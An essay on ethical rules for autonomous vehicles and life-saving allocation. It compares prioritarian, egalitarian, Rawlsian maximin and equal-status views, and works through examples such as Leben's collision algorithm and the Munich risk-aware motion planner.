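Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, raised a different difficulty for the ex post version, using cases of graded impairments. A young adult will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, with equal probability, and has to choose a treatment before knowing which. One treatment helps only with the slight impairment, and the other only with the very severe one. If the possible gains in well-being are equal, the patient may reasonably be indifferent between the treatments, and so may a stranger who chooses for them. Now suppose there are two patients, one who will have the slight impairment and one who will have the very severe one. Here it seems the stranger should help the one who will be worse off. A prioritarian who applies the curve to final outcomes has to favour the treatment for the very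 severe impairment in both cases.

Suppose a driverless car is carrying one passenger and nobody else is nearby. It can brake hard, which is certain to cause a moderate injury and leave the passenger with a well-being of 49. Or it can steer onto a slope, with an even chance that the passenger escapes unhurt at 100 or suffers a disabling injury at 4. The slope gives an expected well-being of 52, which is better than 49. But if we take the square root of well-being in each outcome before averaging, braking scores 7 and the slope scores (10 + 2)/2, or 6. A car following ex post prioritarianism would therefore brake, even though this gives the passenger the worse prospect and benefits nobody else.

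The objection, as Agmon and Hitchens (2019) describe it in *Prioritarianism*, is that the view treats choices for one person like choices between several. Someone choosing for a single person may reason prudentially, weighing that person's possible futures as the person would. Extra weight for the worse off seems appropriate only when people's interests conflict, and the lone passenger's interests conflict with no one else's.

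Parfit replied that the extra weight can also apply when a choice affects only one person. A choice can affect how much the passenger actually benefits as well as how much they can expect to benefit, and a benefit would matter more if it came in the future where things had gone badly for them. This reply is consistent, but it will mostly persuade people who already find the view plausible in such cases. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. He allows that it may disregard the unity of a single life, but denies that this straightforwardly counts against a view about justice between people. A prioritarian could also say that the formula only ranks outcomes, and that other considerations, such as a passenger's own wishes, can affect what one should do.

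These replies seem adequate for a philosophical theory but less so for a car's software, which has to produce a single choice. A programmer could let the car maximise the expected well-being of a lone passenger and use the curve only when several people are at risk. But then adding a second person with a tiny stake in the choice would change how the car treats the first. The ex ante version doesn't need to switch rules, because for one person it always picks the option with the higher expected well-being.

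If the only possible outcomes are death and survival, the objection does not arise even for the ex post version, because it then chooses whatever gives the lone passenger the best chance of living. The objection applies to software that also weighs injuries or years of life.

### When everyone's prospects would be better

When several people are affected, the ex post version can choose an option that gives every one of them lower expected well-being, which violates the ex-ante Pareto principle that Harsanyi relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Carlie and Dave. A coin toss leaves one of them at 80 and the other at 20, so each has an expected well-being of 50. The alternative gives both a little less than 50 for certain. If well-being is valued by its square root, the certain outcome is better as long as each person gets more than 45, so an ex post prioritarian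 would choose a certain 46 for each over the coin toss.

Equality could justify that choice, since the sure outcome is perfectly equal. But Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, presents a case where the ex post version also makes things less equal. One option is a gamble in which two people both end at 4 or both end at 100, with equal probability. The other is a sure outcome in which one person ends at 36 and the other at 49. The gamble gives each person an expectation of 52 and always leaves them equal. With square roots, it scores 12 and the sure outcome scores 13, so the ex post version ranks the sure outcome higher, even though it lowers both people's expectations and creates inequality. This happens because the curve that gives extra weight to badly off people also gives extra weight to outcomes where everyone is badly off.

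*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2024) shows that a prioritarian can avoid Ord's case by using a third rule. This rule assigns each possible outcome the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it, then ranks options by the expectation of those levels. For the pair at 36 and 49, the average of their square roots is 6.5, so this level is 6.5 squared, or 42.25. The gamble ranks higher because its expected level is 52. When there is no risk, this rule ranks outcomes exactly as the other two prioritarian rules do, but it avoids the extra caution about gambles that affect everyone alike.

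It still fails in the case of Carlie and Dave, where every prioritarian rule must violate either dominance or ex-ante Pareto. *Dominance* is the principle that an option certain to have a better outcome is the better option. By the square-root measure, an outcome where both have 46 is better than one where they have 80 and 20 in either order, so the sure option has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands. Dominance therefore requires the sure 46, while ex-ante Pareto requires the coin. A utilitarian has no such conflict, since 80 and 20 add up to more than 46 and 46.

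To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi has to assume that a gamble is as good for a person as its expected well-being, and a prioritarian could deny this. Adler and Holtug's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains that if a concave curve measures how good gambles are for each person, the resulting prioritarian ranking uses that same curve. The ex post version then satisfies ex-ante Pareto, and the lone passenger's car brakes for the passenger's own sake. But this works only if the two curves match exactly, and it is unclear why the right amount of personal caution should equal the right amount of priority between people.

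### Software that replans many times a second

The ex ante version satisfies ex ante Pareto for any single choice, which is its main attraction. Gustafsson proves that it fails the principle over a series of choices. His case has a chance event followed by a choice, and the numbers from the lone passenger's dilemma can illustrate it. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the car can either leave both Alice and Bob at 49 or leave Alice at 100 and Bob at 4. If it lands tails, the choice is the same with Alice and Bob reversed. Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains, so a prioritarian with the square-root curve chooses 49 for both in either case (a score of 14 against 12). Before the toss, each person could expect 49 from that plan and 52 from always choosing the unequal outcome. Following the rule at every step therefore gives both people worse prospects.

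The proof works for any strictly concave curve, not just the square root. Because such a curve flattens, there is always some loss for one person that outweighs a slightly larger gain for another who starts at the same level. The chance event then gives each person an equal chance of gaining or losing.

The running example has the same structure. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people will cycle and which will ride in the car. Once they meet on the road, B is better under the logarithmic rule, whichever of them is on the bicycle. Before the toss, each is in the position of Harsanyi's equal-chance chooser, who is slightly safer under A. A company that applied the rule before the toss to set the car's policy would therefore choose A, while software that applied the same rule in traffic would choose B.

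A driverless car faces this problem constantly, because it recalculates its path many times a second as new sensor data arrive. Before each recalculation, chance events have improved one person's prospects and worsened another's. The ex ante rule then gives more weight to whoever now has the worse prospects, even if the original plan was better for both. A programmer could make the car stick to the plan, as a person could. Gustafsson considers such a *resolute* version of the rule, which judges every later choice by the expectations people had at a fixed earlier moment.

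It is hard to say which moment that should be. On the day a company releases its software, hardly anyone knows whether they will meet the car as a cyclist or a passenger, but by the start of a trip most people do. Gustafsson argues that any particular choice of moment is arbitrary. Letting each decision-maker start from their own first choice does not help, because two of them may each begin after the coin has landed and together produce the plan that is worse for both people. Two cars from different companies could do this. Starting from the beginning of time would treat everyone alike in this respect, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had any expected well-being then.

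He also objects that a resolute agent will sometimes knowingly favour the better off. After the coin has landed heads, the agent would leave Alice at 100 and Bob at 4 because of an expectation Bob had before the toss but no longer has. That seems to abandon priority in the very case where it was supposed to apply. A company can avoid inconsistent behaviour by locking in a policy before its cars drive, but this doesn't answer the objection. The company also still has to decide whose prospects to count and from when.

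The ex post version avoids this kind of reversal. It assigns a value to each final outcome and maximises the expected value, so a plan that was best at the start stays best as the software learns more, provided the software updates its probabilities correctly. If the only outcomes are death and survival, it also satisfies ex-ante Pareto, since it minimises expected deaths. Gustafsson concludes that ex-ante Pareto gives no good reason to prefer the ex ante version, because both versions sometimes make everyone's prospects worse. The case for the ex post version is stronger than this for software that repeatedly replans around a risk of death.

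### Why Adler defends the ex post version

Adler, who writes about government policies that reduce the risk of death, defends ex post prioritarianism mainly by appeal to Dominance, the principle that a decision-maker should choose an option if she knows its outcome will be better whatever the unknown details are. If she knew the outcome of each option, she should choose the better one, and it would be odd to choose differently merely because she lacks details that wouldn't change which is better. Adler adds that a rational person should follow the advice of someone who shares her aims and has full information, if she can work out what that advice would be.

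The ex ante version breaks this principle in the case of the hospital with one donated lung and two equally ill patients, Ann and Ben. Suppose tossing a coin delays the operation and leaves whoever gets the lung in slightly worse health. An ex ante prioritarian would still toss the coin if the harm were small enough, because giving the lung to Ann immediately leaves Ben with no chance. But whichever way the coin lands, one patient will die and the other will survive in worse health than if the hospital had not waited. An adviser who already knew the result would advise against the toss, and the doctors can work this out without knowing the result.

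Adler concedes that most theorists in his field probably accept ex-ante Pareto, but he thinks it loses its appeal once one looks at what will actually happen. Suppose that one policy gives three people 50 each, while another gives them 70, 50 and 30 and leaves it to chance who gets which. Everyone's expected outcome is 50 either way, so the principle treats the policies as equally good. But compared with the first policy, the second is certain to leave one person 20 worse off and another 20 better off, and a prioritarian believes that the loss matters more than the gain, even though nobody knows in advance who will lose.

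He also rejects the rule that avoids the problem in Ord's case. That rule can make a choice between two policies depend on the well-being of someone whom neither policy affects, even though a fully informed adviser would ignore that person. It can also change its ranking when everyone's individual chances stay the same. With square roots, it assigns 53 to a gamble that leaves two people both at 25 or both at 81, but only 49 to one that leaves one at 25 and the other at 81. Before software using this rule could compare two options, it would need to predict whether people would do well or badly together and how well off everyone else was.

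Adler's argument is strong if only the well-being in final outcomes matters. Someone who thinks Ben had a claim to a fair chance at the lung will think the coin toss has a value that the adviser leaves out. That person has a reason to resist Dominance, but the reason is fairness, not the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people with worse lives.

On the version that Adler defends, the cyclist gets extra weight for having a worse life, but not merely for being in greater danger. Suppose that she has had a hard life, and that her lifetime well-being will be 36 if she survives and 9 if she dies. The passenger's will be 64 or 36. Moving from A to B raises the cyclist's expected well-being by 2.7 (10% of 27) and lowers the passenger's by 3.36 (12% of 28), so a utilitarian keeps A. If the ex post prioritarian takes the square root of each well-being level, the cyclist's gain is from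 3 to 6 and the passenger's loss is from 8 to 6. Ten per cent of 3 is 0.30 and 12% of 2 is 0.24, so the ex post prioritarian chooses B. If the passenger had the harder life instead, the same rule would favour A even more strongly than it does when the two are alike.

A hospital may have enough information to make such comparisons, if it can decide how age affects lifetime well-being, but a car does not. If the car's designers learned that cyclists in a city were poorer on average than people in cars, they could give cyclists as a group extra weight. But the car would then favor a wealthy cyclist over a poor taxi passenger.

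## Equal risk and the worst-placed person: egalitarian and Rawlsian views

Someone may think the cyclist deserves extra protection simply because she is in more danger, however well her life has gone. Ex post prioritarianism gives this reason no weight, and the logarithmic ex ante version gives it very little when risks are small. Two other rules address it directly. One makes everyone's chance of dying as equal as possible, and the other, maximin, makes the highest chance of dying as low as possible. In the running example, both rules select option C, where the cyclist and the passenger each have an 18% chance of dying, although C has more expected deaths than A or B.

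The two aims are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice. Adding a fourth option, D, which gives each person a 40% chance of dying, shows how they differ.

| Option | Cyclist's fatality chance | Passenger's fatality chance | Gap | Highest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 28 points | 30% | 0.32 |
| B | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 20% | 0.34 |
| C | 18% | 18% | 0 | 18% | 0.36 |
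| D | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0.80 |

A rule that measures only the gap treats C and D as equally good and ranks D above A, even though D is worse than A for the cyclist and far worse for the passenger. This is Parfit's levelling-down objection, and a programmer could face it in practice. Maximin avoids the problem here by ranking D last, because D's 40% risk is the highest in the table.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a starker case. One option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm. The other gives one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury and leaves the other safe. A system that considered only equality would choose the first option, because it harms both people equally.

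### What an egalitarian can reply

Few egalitarians care about nothing but equality. Most would say that D is better than A in one respect and much worse overall. A simple way to write this down is to add a penalty for inequality to the expected deaths:

badness = expected deaths + k × gap

The number k sets how much the gap matters. Among A, B and C, the best option is A if k is below 1/11, B if k is between 1/11 and 1/3, and C if k is above 1/3. D beats A only if k exceeds about 1.7.

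A little rearranging shows where levelling down begins. If p is the higher of the two fatality chances and q the lower, the badness is

p + q + k(p − q) = (1 + k)p + (1 − k)q

With k at 0.5, a point of risk for the worst-placed person counts three times as much as a point for the other person. At k = 1, the lower chance drops out and the badness is twice the higher chance, so for two people maximin is the egalitarian formula with k set to 1. When k is above 1, the weight on q is negative, so putting the safer person in more danger lowers the badness. An egalitarian who keeps k below 1 therefore never recommends levelling down, and can still choose C.

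This answers the practical worry, but Parfit's complaint was that D is not better than A in any respect, since nobody gains. Egalitarians can reply that a state of affairs may be good in some way without being good for anyone. If a swindler prospers while his victims struggle, many people would see some justice in his losing part of his fortune, even if the victims got nothing back. But the analogy is limited, because the swindler deserves to do worse than his victims, whereas the passenger has done nothing to deserve a 40% chance of dying.

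Equal chances can still lead to unequal outcomes. Suppose an egalitarian judges ex post and wants to avoid the outcome in which one person dies and the other lives. If the risks are independent, the chance of that outcome is 30.8% under A, 28.4% under B, 29.5% under C and 48% under D, so this egalitarian ranks B first and D last. But the ex post version also has a levelling-down case, since an option that was certain to kill both people would leave no inequality.

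### Rawls's veil and Leben's collision algorithm

Maximin became famous through John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wanted terms of cooperation that reasonable people could accept. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains, people who know their own position tend to bargain for themselves, so the well-off defend the current arrangement and the badly off want to renegotiate it. Rawls therefore imagined people choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides who they are and where they will end up. He held that they would choose the terms that do most for whoever turns out worst off. They would guard against the worst position because, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, they cannot assume an equal chance of ending up in each one.

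The philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a procedure for crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car needs to know who is involved, which actions it can take, and how likely each person is to survive each action. It then works as follows:

1. For each action, find the lowest survival chance that anyone would have.
2. Choose the action for which that lowest chance is highest.
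3. If two or more actions tie, set the tied value aside and compare the next lowest chances. If nothing separates the actions in the end, choose at random.

The tie-break and the random choice are Leben's additions to Rawls. Suppose two actions both leave the cyclist with an 82% chance of surviving, while the passenger's chance is 90% under the first and 95% under the second. The lowest chances tie, so the car compares 90% with 95% and chooses the second action. After a tie, a programmer would have to set aside only one person's value from each action. Suppose three people have survival chances of 50%, 50% and 90% under one action and 50%, 80% and 90% under another. If the car dropped every 50%, it would compare 90% with 80% and choose the first action, which is worse for one person and better for nobody.

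Philosophical Disquisitions describes a case with one passenger and four pedestrians who have stumbled into the road. If the car brakes, it will hit the pedestrians, and their survival chances will fall from 99% to 5%. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's will fall from 99% to 1%. A Rawlsian algorithm chooses the option whose lowest survival chance is higher, so it brakes. Braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths, against about 1.0 for swerving.

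The choice also depends on very small differences in survival chances. If the passenger had a 6% chance of surviving the wall instead of 1%, the car would swerve. An error of five percentage points in one estimate could determine whether the car sends four people or one into a collision that hardly anyone survives. Crash software is unlikely to estimate survival chances that precisely.

### Does the veil lead to maximin?

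Leben argues that the car should do what a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. The 2017 paper follows Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin, and most of the dispute is about that assumption. Someone who knew that she was equally likely to be any of the five people would have about a 76% chance of dying if the car braked and about a 21% chance if it swerved, so pure self-interest would lead her to choose swerving. For her to use maximin instead, the veil of ignorance has to hide the fact that four of the five people are pedestrians, or at least stop her from using that fact.

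The algorithm uses the chance that a pedestrian survives a collision but ignores the chance of being a pedestrian, which looks odd. A Rawlsian can defend this by saying that the chance of survival is a fact about the world, which crash records can help estimate, while the chance of being a pedestrian is a fiction, because the passenger never had a four-in-five chance of being somebody else. But this does not show that maximin is the right rule for someone who has no probabilities to go on. She might equally judge each option by its best position, or by a mixture of the best and the worst.

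Leben argues more broadly in *Ethics for Robots* that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that maximin is the solution. The standard illustration is the prisoners' dilemma. Two prisoners who inform on each other get five years each, but they would have got two years each if both had kept silent. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by informing, so they need some rule that holds them to silence.

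That explains why self-interested people would want a rule against option D, which is worse for both the cyclist and the passenger than any other option, but not why they would want C. Moving between A, B and C always makes one person safer and the other less safe, so cooperating to choose among them cannot benefit both.

Philosophical Disquisitions also reports Leben's replies to objections. One objection is that survival chances leave out too much, such as how many years a person has left. Leben says that designers could include such information, though collecting it would have social drawbacks. Another is that the algorithm rewards people for being more vulnerable, since it protects the person with the lowest chance of survival. Leben replies that these dilemmas are rare and that precautions benefit people the rest of the time. This reply is convincing if the rule applies only in emergencies,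 but less so if it also sets the car's lane position during ordinary driving.

The last objection is that hitting four people to spare one is hard to accept. Leben replies that any rule gives some unwelcome results if a machine follows it consistently, and that this result looks less strange to someone who does not know which of the five she will be. The first point is true, but it doesn't help us choose between rules, because some unwelcome results are much worse than others.

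### One person against ninety-nine

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. Geisslinger notes a complaint in the literature that maximin gives undue weight to the moral claims of the worst-off. For example, a system might have two options that affect a hundred people. Under the first, one person has a 49% chance of surviving and the other 99 are safe. Under the second, each of the hundred has a 50% chance. Maximin selects the second because it raises the lowest chance of survival from 49% to 50%, even though expected deaths rise from 0.51 to 50.

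Equality also favors the second option, since it gives everyone the same chance. Ex ante prioritarians can avoid choosing it even if they give great priority to people with poor prospects. In the running example, a value of about 20 on the family of curves with parameter γ was enough to select C. Here γ would have to be about 229 for the prioritarian rule to agree with maximin.

Defenders of Rawls often appeal to the separateness of persons, arguing that small gains to many people should not add up to outweigh a large loss to one. That principle counts against maximin here. The person in danger gains one percentage point from the second option, while each of the other 99 loses fifty, so comparing people one at a time still favours the first option. The same comparison favours A over C in the running example, because the passenger would lose more under C than the cyclist would gain.

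A better reply is that Rawls meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, so it should govern a policy rather than a single crash. Suppose each of the hundred people is equally likely to be the one in danger. Beforehand, the first option gives each of them a 0.51% chance of dying, and the second gives each a 50% chance. Maximin now selects the first. Whenever everyone faces the same prospects in advance, the highest chance of dying equals the average, so maximin selects the option with the fewest expected deaths.

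If everyone cycled half the time, maximin applied to the policy would select A in the running example. But if someone always cycles, it would select C, which is safest for that person. This version of the rule is much easier to defend because it protects people who are repeatedly in danger. However, it needs information about how people travel over months or years, which Leben's algorithm does not use.

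### How the Munich planner works

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have built a planner that combines these principles. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a car that generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each path. It discards paths that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a risk limit, as long as a better path exists. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score and follows the one with the lowest. Geisslinger's thesis describes a version that looks two seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second.

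Risk is again collision probability times harm. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, and the planner turns the spread of those predictions into a collision probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1. To estimate it, the planner first works out how abruptly the collision would change a road user's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

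where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car meets a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The planner puts the result into a second formula:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and depend on where the impact lands and whether the person is inside a vehicle. H is the probability of an injury that doctors grade as serious or worse, so the planner's "risk" approximates the chance of such an injury, not the chance of death. The model leaves out age, sex and other personal traits. Because risk changes along a path, the planner uses the path's highest value.

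In one example from the thesis, a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. The car overtakes if there is no risk limit but stays behind if the limit is one in ten million, even though nobody has programmed a rule about overtaking scooters. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner considers only risk and ignores comfort and travel time.

For n risks R₁ to Rₙ, the risk cost of a path has four parts:

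| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | lower the risk overall |
| Equality, J_E | average of the gaps between all pairs of risks | share the risk evenly |
| Worst harm, J_M | (highest harm)ˢ, with s at least 1 | avoid the severest collision |
| Responsibility, J_R | r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to just under 1 | give less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger |

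The thesis combines them like this:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle matters. The 2022 paper leaves out the division by n in the last term. With four road users and a responsibility value of 0.5, the total-risk term counts a person's risk at a quarter of w_B, while the responsibility term subtracts half. Unless the other terms made up the difference, the car would lower its cost by endangering that person. With the division, the two terms together always count risk to anyone as bad, but less so for those responsible.

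### Worst harm is not highest risk

Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-harm term to Rawls and describe it as priority for the worst-off, but it differs from Leben's rule. Leben compares survival chances, which fall when a collision becomes more likely. The worst-harm term depends only on how bad a collision would be if it happened, so it favors a certain collision with a harm of 0.8 over a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9. The exponent s changes the size of the term but not which path has the lowest value.

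For the same reason, J_M does not help the cyclist in the running example. If a collision would be equally severe under every option, J_M is the same for all of them, and the choice depends on total risk and equality. The table counts only the two fatality chances as risks and leaves out J_M and responsibility. One column gives total risk and equality the same weight, as in the 2022 paper's simulations. The other uses weights of 0.53 and 0.12, which Geisslinger later took from a survey.

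| Option | Average risk | Gap | Cost with equal weights | Cost with survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.118 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.097 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.212 |

Both sets of weights select C. But equal weights rank D above A, so a car with only those two paths would choose D, which is worse for both people. Because J_B is an average and J_E is the full gap, equal weights amount to k = 2 in the egalitarian formula, within the range where levelling down occurs. The survey weights amount to a k of about 0.45, well below that range. Equal weights give equality more influence here than most egalitarians would want, even though they sound neutral.

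The survey was an attempt to apply the veil of ignorance. Its 247 usable participants chose between pairs of risk distributions in which they had no place themselves, and Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each person's nine answers. On average, total risk received 53.5% of the weight, worst harm 34.7% and equality 11.7%. Most participants were men, and the sample leaned heavily towards Germans in their twenties, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

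### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the combined planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not calculate risk. Among the hundred highest risks in each group of road users, the combined planner gave exposed people much lower risks than the selfish planner, while the car's own risks were similar.

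The thesis repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. It added up the harm from all the simulated collisions:

| Planner | People in the car | All other road users | Exposed road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
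| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut harm to exposed road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from exposed people to the car. Harm to the car rose by 0.51, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by more, from 3.16 to 4.23 (calculated by subtracting the exposed group's harm from that of all other road users).

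The equality-only planner protected exposed people best. Compared with the total-risk planner, it reduced harm to them by 0.69 units but increased harm to everyone else by about 6 units, nearly all of it to the car. This is close to levelling down, though not strictly so, because one group gained. The worst-harm planner did badly for everybody. Exposed people suffered more harm under it than under the selfish planner, which gave no weight to harm to them. A rule meant to put the worst-off first can fail to protect them if it ignores how likely the harm is.

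The total-risk planner did almost as well for exposed people as the combined one, with 1.58 against 1.50, and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the protection seems to come from counting everyone's risk with a realistic model of harm, and little from the egalitarian terms. The 2022 paper warns that the simulations produced few accidents, so a difference of 0.08 may mean nothing. The larger gaps between the planners are less likely to be due to chance.

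Adding a risk limit to the combined planner helped more than adjusting the weights. Total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but only to 12.73 with a stricter limit of one in a million. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles following fixed scripts, so a car that slowed or stopped out of caution could be hit from behind by a vehicle that never reacted.

The scripts also made the responsibility term impossible to test, because the car was always responsible for avoiding a collision. The planner accounted only for uncertainty about where others would go, not for errors in detecting them. In early 2023, TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on public roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

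### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, keep the Munich harm model and the terms for total risk, equality and worst harm, but drop the term for responsibility. Their software learns by trial and error in a simulator that replays traffic recorded by Waymo, rather than scoring a fixed set of paths. It earns rewards for progress and smooth driving, while a constraint limits the ethical risk it accumulates. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the training repeats them more often. They report that the method reduced ethical risk compared with their baseline planners and still drove well.

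They say that they treat all road users equally and that a designer could add extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists. But the training rewards already include some extra weight, since the penalty is 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. The simulator also gives the car the real future paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some random error added, which is more information than a car on the street would have. The worst-harm term still ignores how likely the harm is.

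Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for assessing risk only from the car's side. They say it overlooks differences in how severe a collision would be for each party and in how well each can predict the other. The first criticism seems mistaken, because the Munich formula assigns very different harms to the cyclist and the car. The second is fair, because a driver with the car in a blind spot cannot react to it, and the planner has no measure of that.

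Their own planner estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. In one merging scenario, the car moved into a narrow gap when other drivers could anticipate the move, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. The collective setting, which averages the car's risk with everyone else's, has no term for equality or for the worst-placed person.

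## Equal status: the view that lives may not be ranked

Some of the rules above depend on how long or how well each person has lived. Defenders of equal status think a machine should not use such facts to choose between people. They hold that everyone has the same claim to be saved, whatever their age, health or usefulness, even when one of these traits would favour someone vulnerable. On their view, a car that can protect only one of a four-year-old girl and an 80-year-old man must not choose the girl on the grounds that she has lived less.

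Equal status requires more than impartiality. The prioritarian rule that favoured option B for a cyclist with a hard life is impartial, because it gives a passenger with a hard life the same extra weight. Equal status also requires that the choice stay the same if people's ages, health and histories change but their fatality chances do not. Minimising expected deaths meets this requirement, and so does maximin. Minimising lost life-years does not, and neither does the ex post prioritarianism that Adler defends. Equal status therefore does not determine which option is right in the running example, where the cyclist and the passenger are alike. It implies only that the right option would stay right if the passenger were 80 and the fatality chances were the same.

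### Taurek's case against counting

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that five lives count for more than one, even though that claim seems to follow if no life counts for more than another. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, summarises Taurek's best-known case. We have a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek thought we have no general duty to save the five, and he himself would toss a coin.

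One of his arguments starts from what David could do if the drug were his. Most people think he could keep it for himself. But if David may let the five die, Taurek argued, we may do so too, unless we have some special duty to them. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets out the same reasoning for a smaller loss, where we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm:

1. If the choice belonged to the man whose arm is at stake, he could permissibly save his arm.
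2. What we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do.
3. So it cannot be true that we ought to save the life rather than the arm.

Few people accept the conclusion, and the second premise is the weak one. The man may be allowed to save his arm because it is his own, but strangers don't have that excuse, and neither does software, which has no arm or life to lose. So even if David could keep his own drug, it doesn't follow that a hospital's allocation program could ignore the five.

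Taurek's other argument is that different people's losses can't be added together. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek wrote, pointing out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Likewise, if five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large as David's. But the headache example is less helpful here than it looks, because a migraine is worse for its sufferer than a headache is for anyone who has one, whereas each of the five stands to lose as much as David does. The argument shows that no single person has a stronger claim than David, but leaves open whether two equal claims can outweigh one.

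Sanders explains that the coin is only a way to acknowledge that each person has as much to lose as the others, and to show equal concern for all of them. He adds that, on this view, everyone would still get a fifty-fifty chance even with one person on one side and ten billion on the other, unless there were some special reason to care more about one side.

### Breaking the tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon looked for a way to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose Ann and Ben each need the whole drug. Their claims are equally strong, so they balance. Now suppose we can save Cara along with Ben. If we still treat the case as a tie, we do what we would have done without her, as if her life made no difference. Her claim should therefore break the tie, and we should save Ben and Cara. The same reasoning leads us to save five people rather than one.

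*The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, by Adams (2020), notes that the tie-breaking argument depends on the moral significance of a single individual, so it does not beg the question against Taurek. Michael Otsuka has objected that the argument still counts groups, because Cara's claim can defeat Ann's only in combination with Ben's. Taurek could add that a coin toss does take Cara into account, since it gives her a 50% chance of living. The tie-breaking argument is persuasive if we owe people rescue and two equal claims cancel out, but if we owe each person an equal chance, the coin toss already gives Cara hers.

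Kamm and Scanlon's reasoning is also harder to apply on a road than in the drug case. Moving the car from A to C would lower a cyclist's chance of dying by 12 percentage points and raise the passenger's by 16. The passenger has more at stake than the cyclist, so there is no tie for a second cyclist to break. Two cyclists would gain 24 points in total, which is more than the passenger would lose, but a rule that compares people one at a time would still favour the passenger. The reasoning therefore gives the same answer as minimising deaths when everyone faces the same danger, but it needs a further principle when the dangers differ.

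### Equal and weighted lotteries

A weighted lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and simply saving the five. Each group's chance of getting the drug is proportional to its size, so the five have a 5/6 chance and David has a 1/6 chance.

| Procedure | David's chance of living | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.67 |
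| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

Over 600 such cases, about 600 people would die if we always saved the five, 1,000 under the weighted lottery and 1,800 under the coin toss. The difference between the two lotteries grows with the size of the larger group. When n people are on one side and one person is on the other, the weighted lottery has

expected deaths = n/(n + 1) × 1 + 1/(n + 1) × n = 2n/(n + 1)

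A weighted lottery between saving one person and saving n others always has fewer than 2 expected deaths, so it adds less than one expected death compared with saving the larger group. A coin toss has (n + 1)/2 expected deaths, or about half a million when n is a million. The weighted lottery still carries a tiny chance that all million people die, and someone who thinks large disasters are worse than the sum of their deaths would object to that.

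Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, argues for these lotteries from fairness and Pareto-optimality, the idea that we should not pass up a benefit to someone when nobody else would lose by it. The two ideas can work together in a die roll where each of the six people is assigned one face. If the roll picks one of the five, that person needs only a fifth of the drug, and withholding the rest would help nobody, so the other four get their doses as well. The five therefore survive on five of the six faces, without anyone having added one person's loss to another's.

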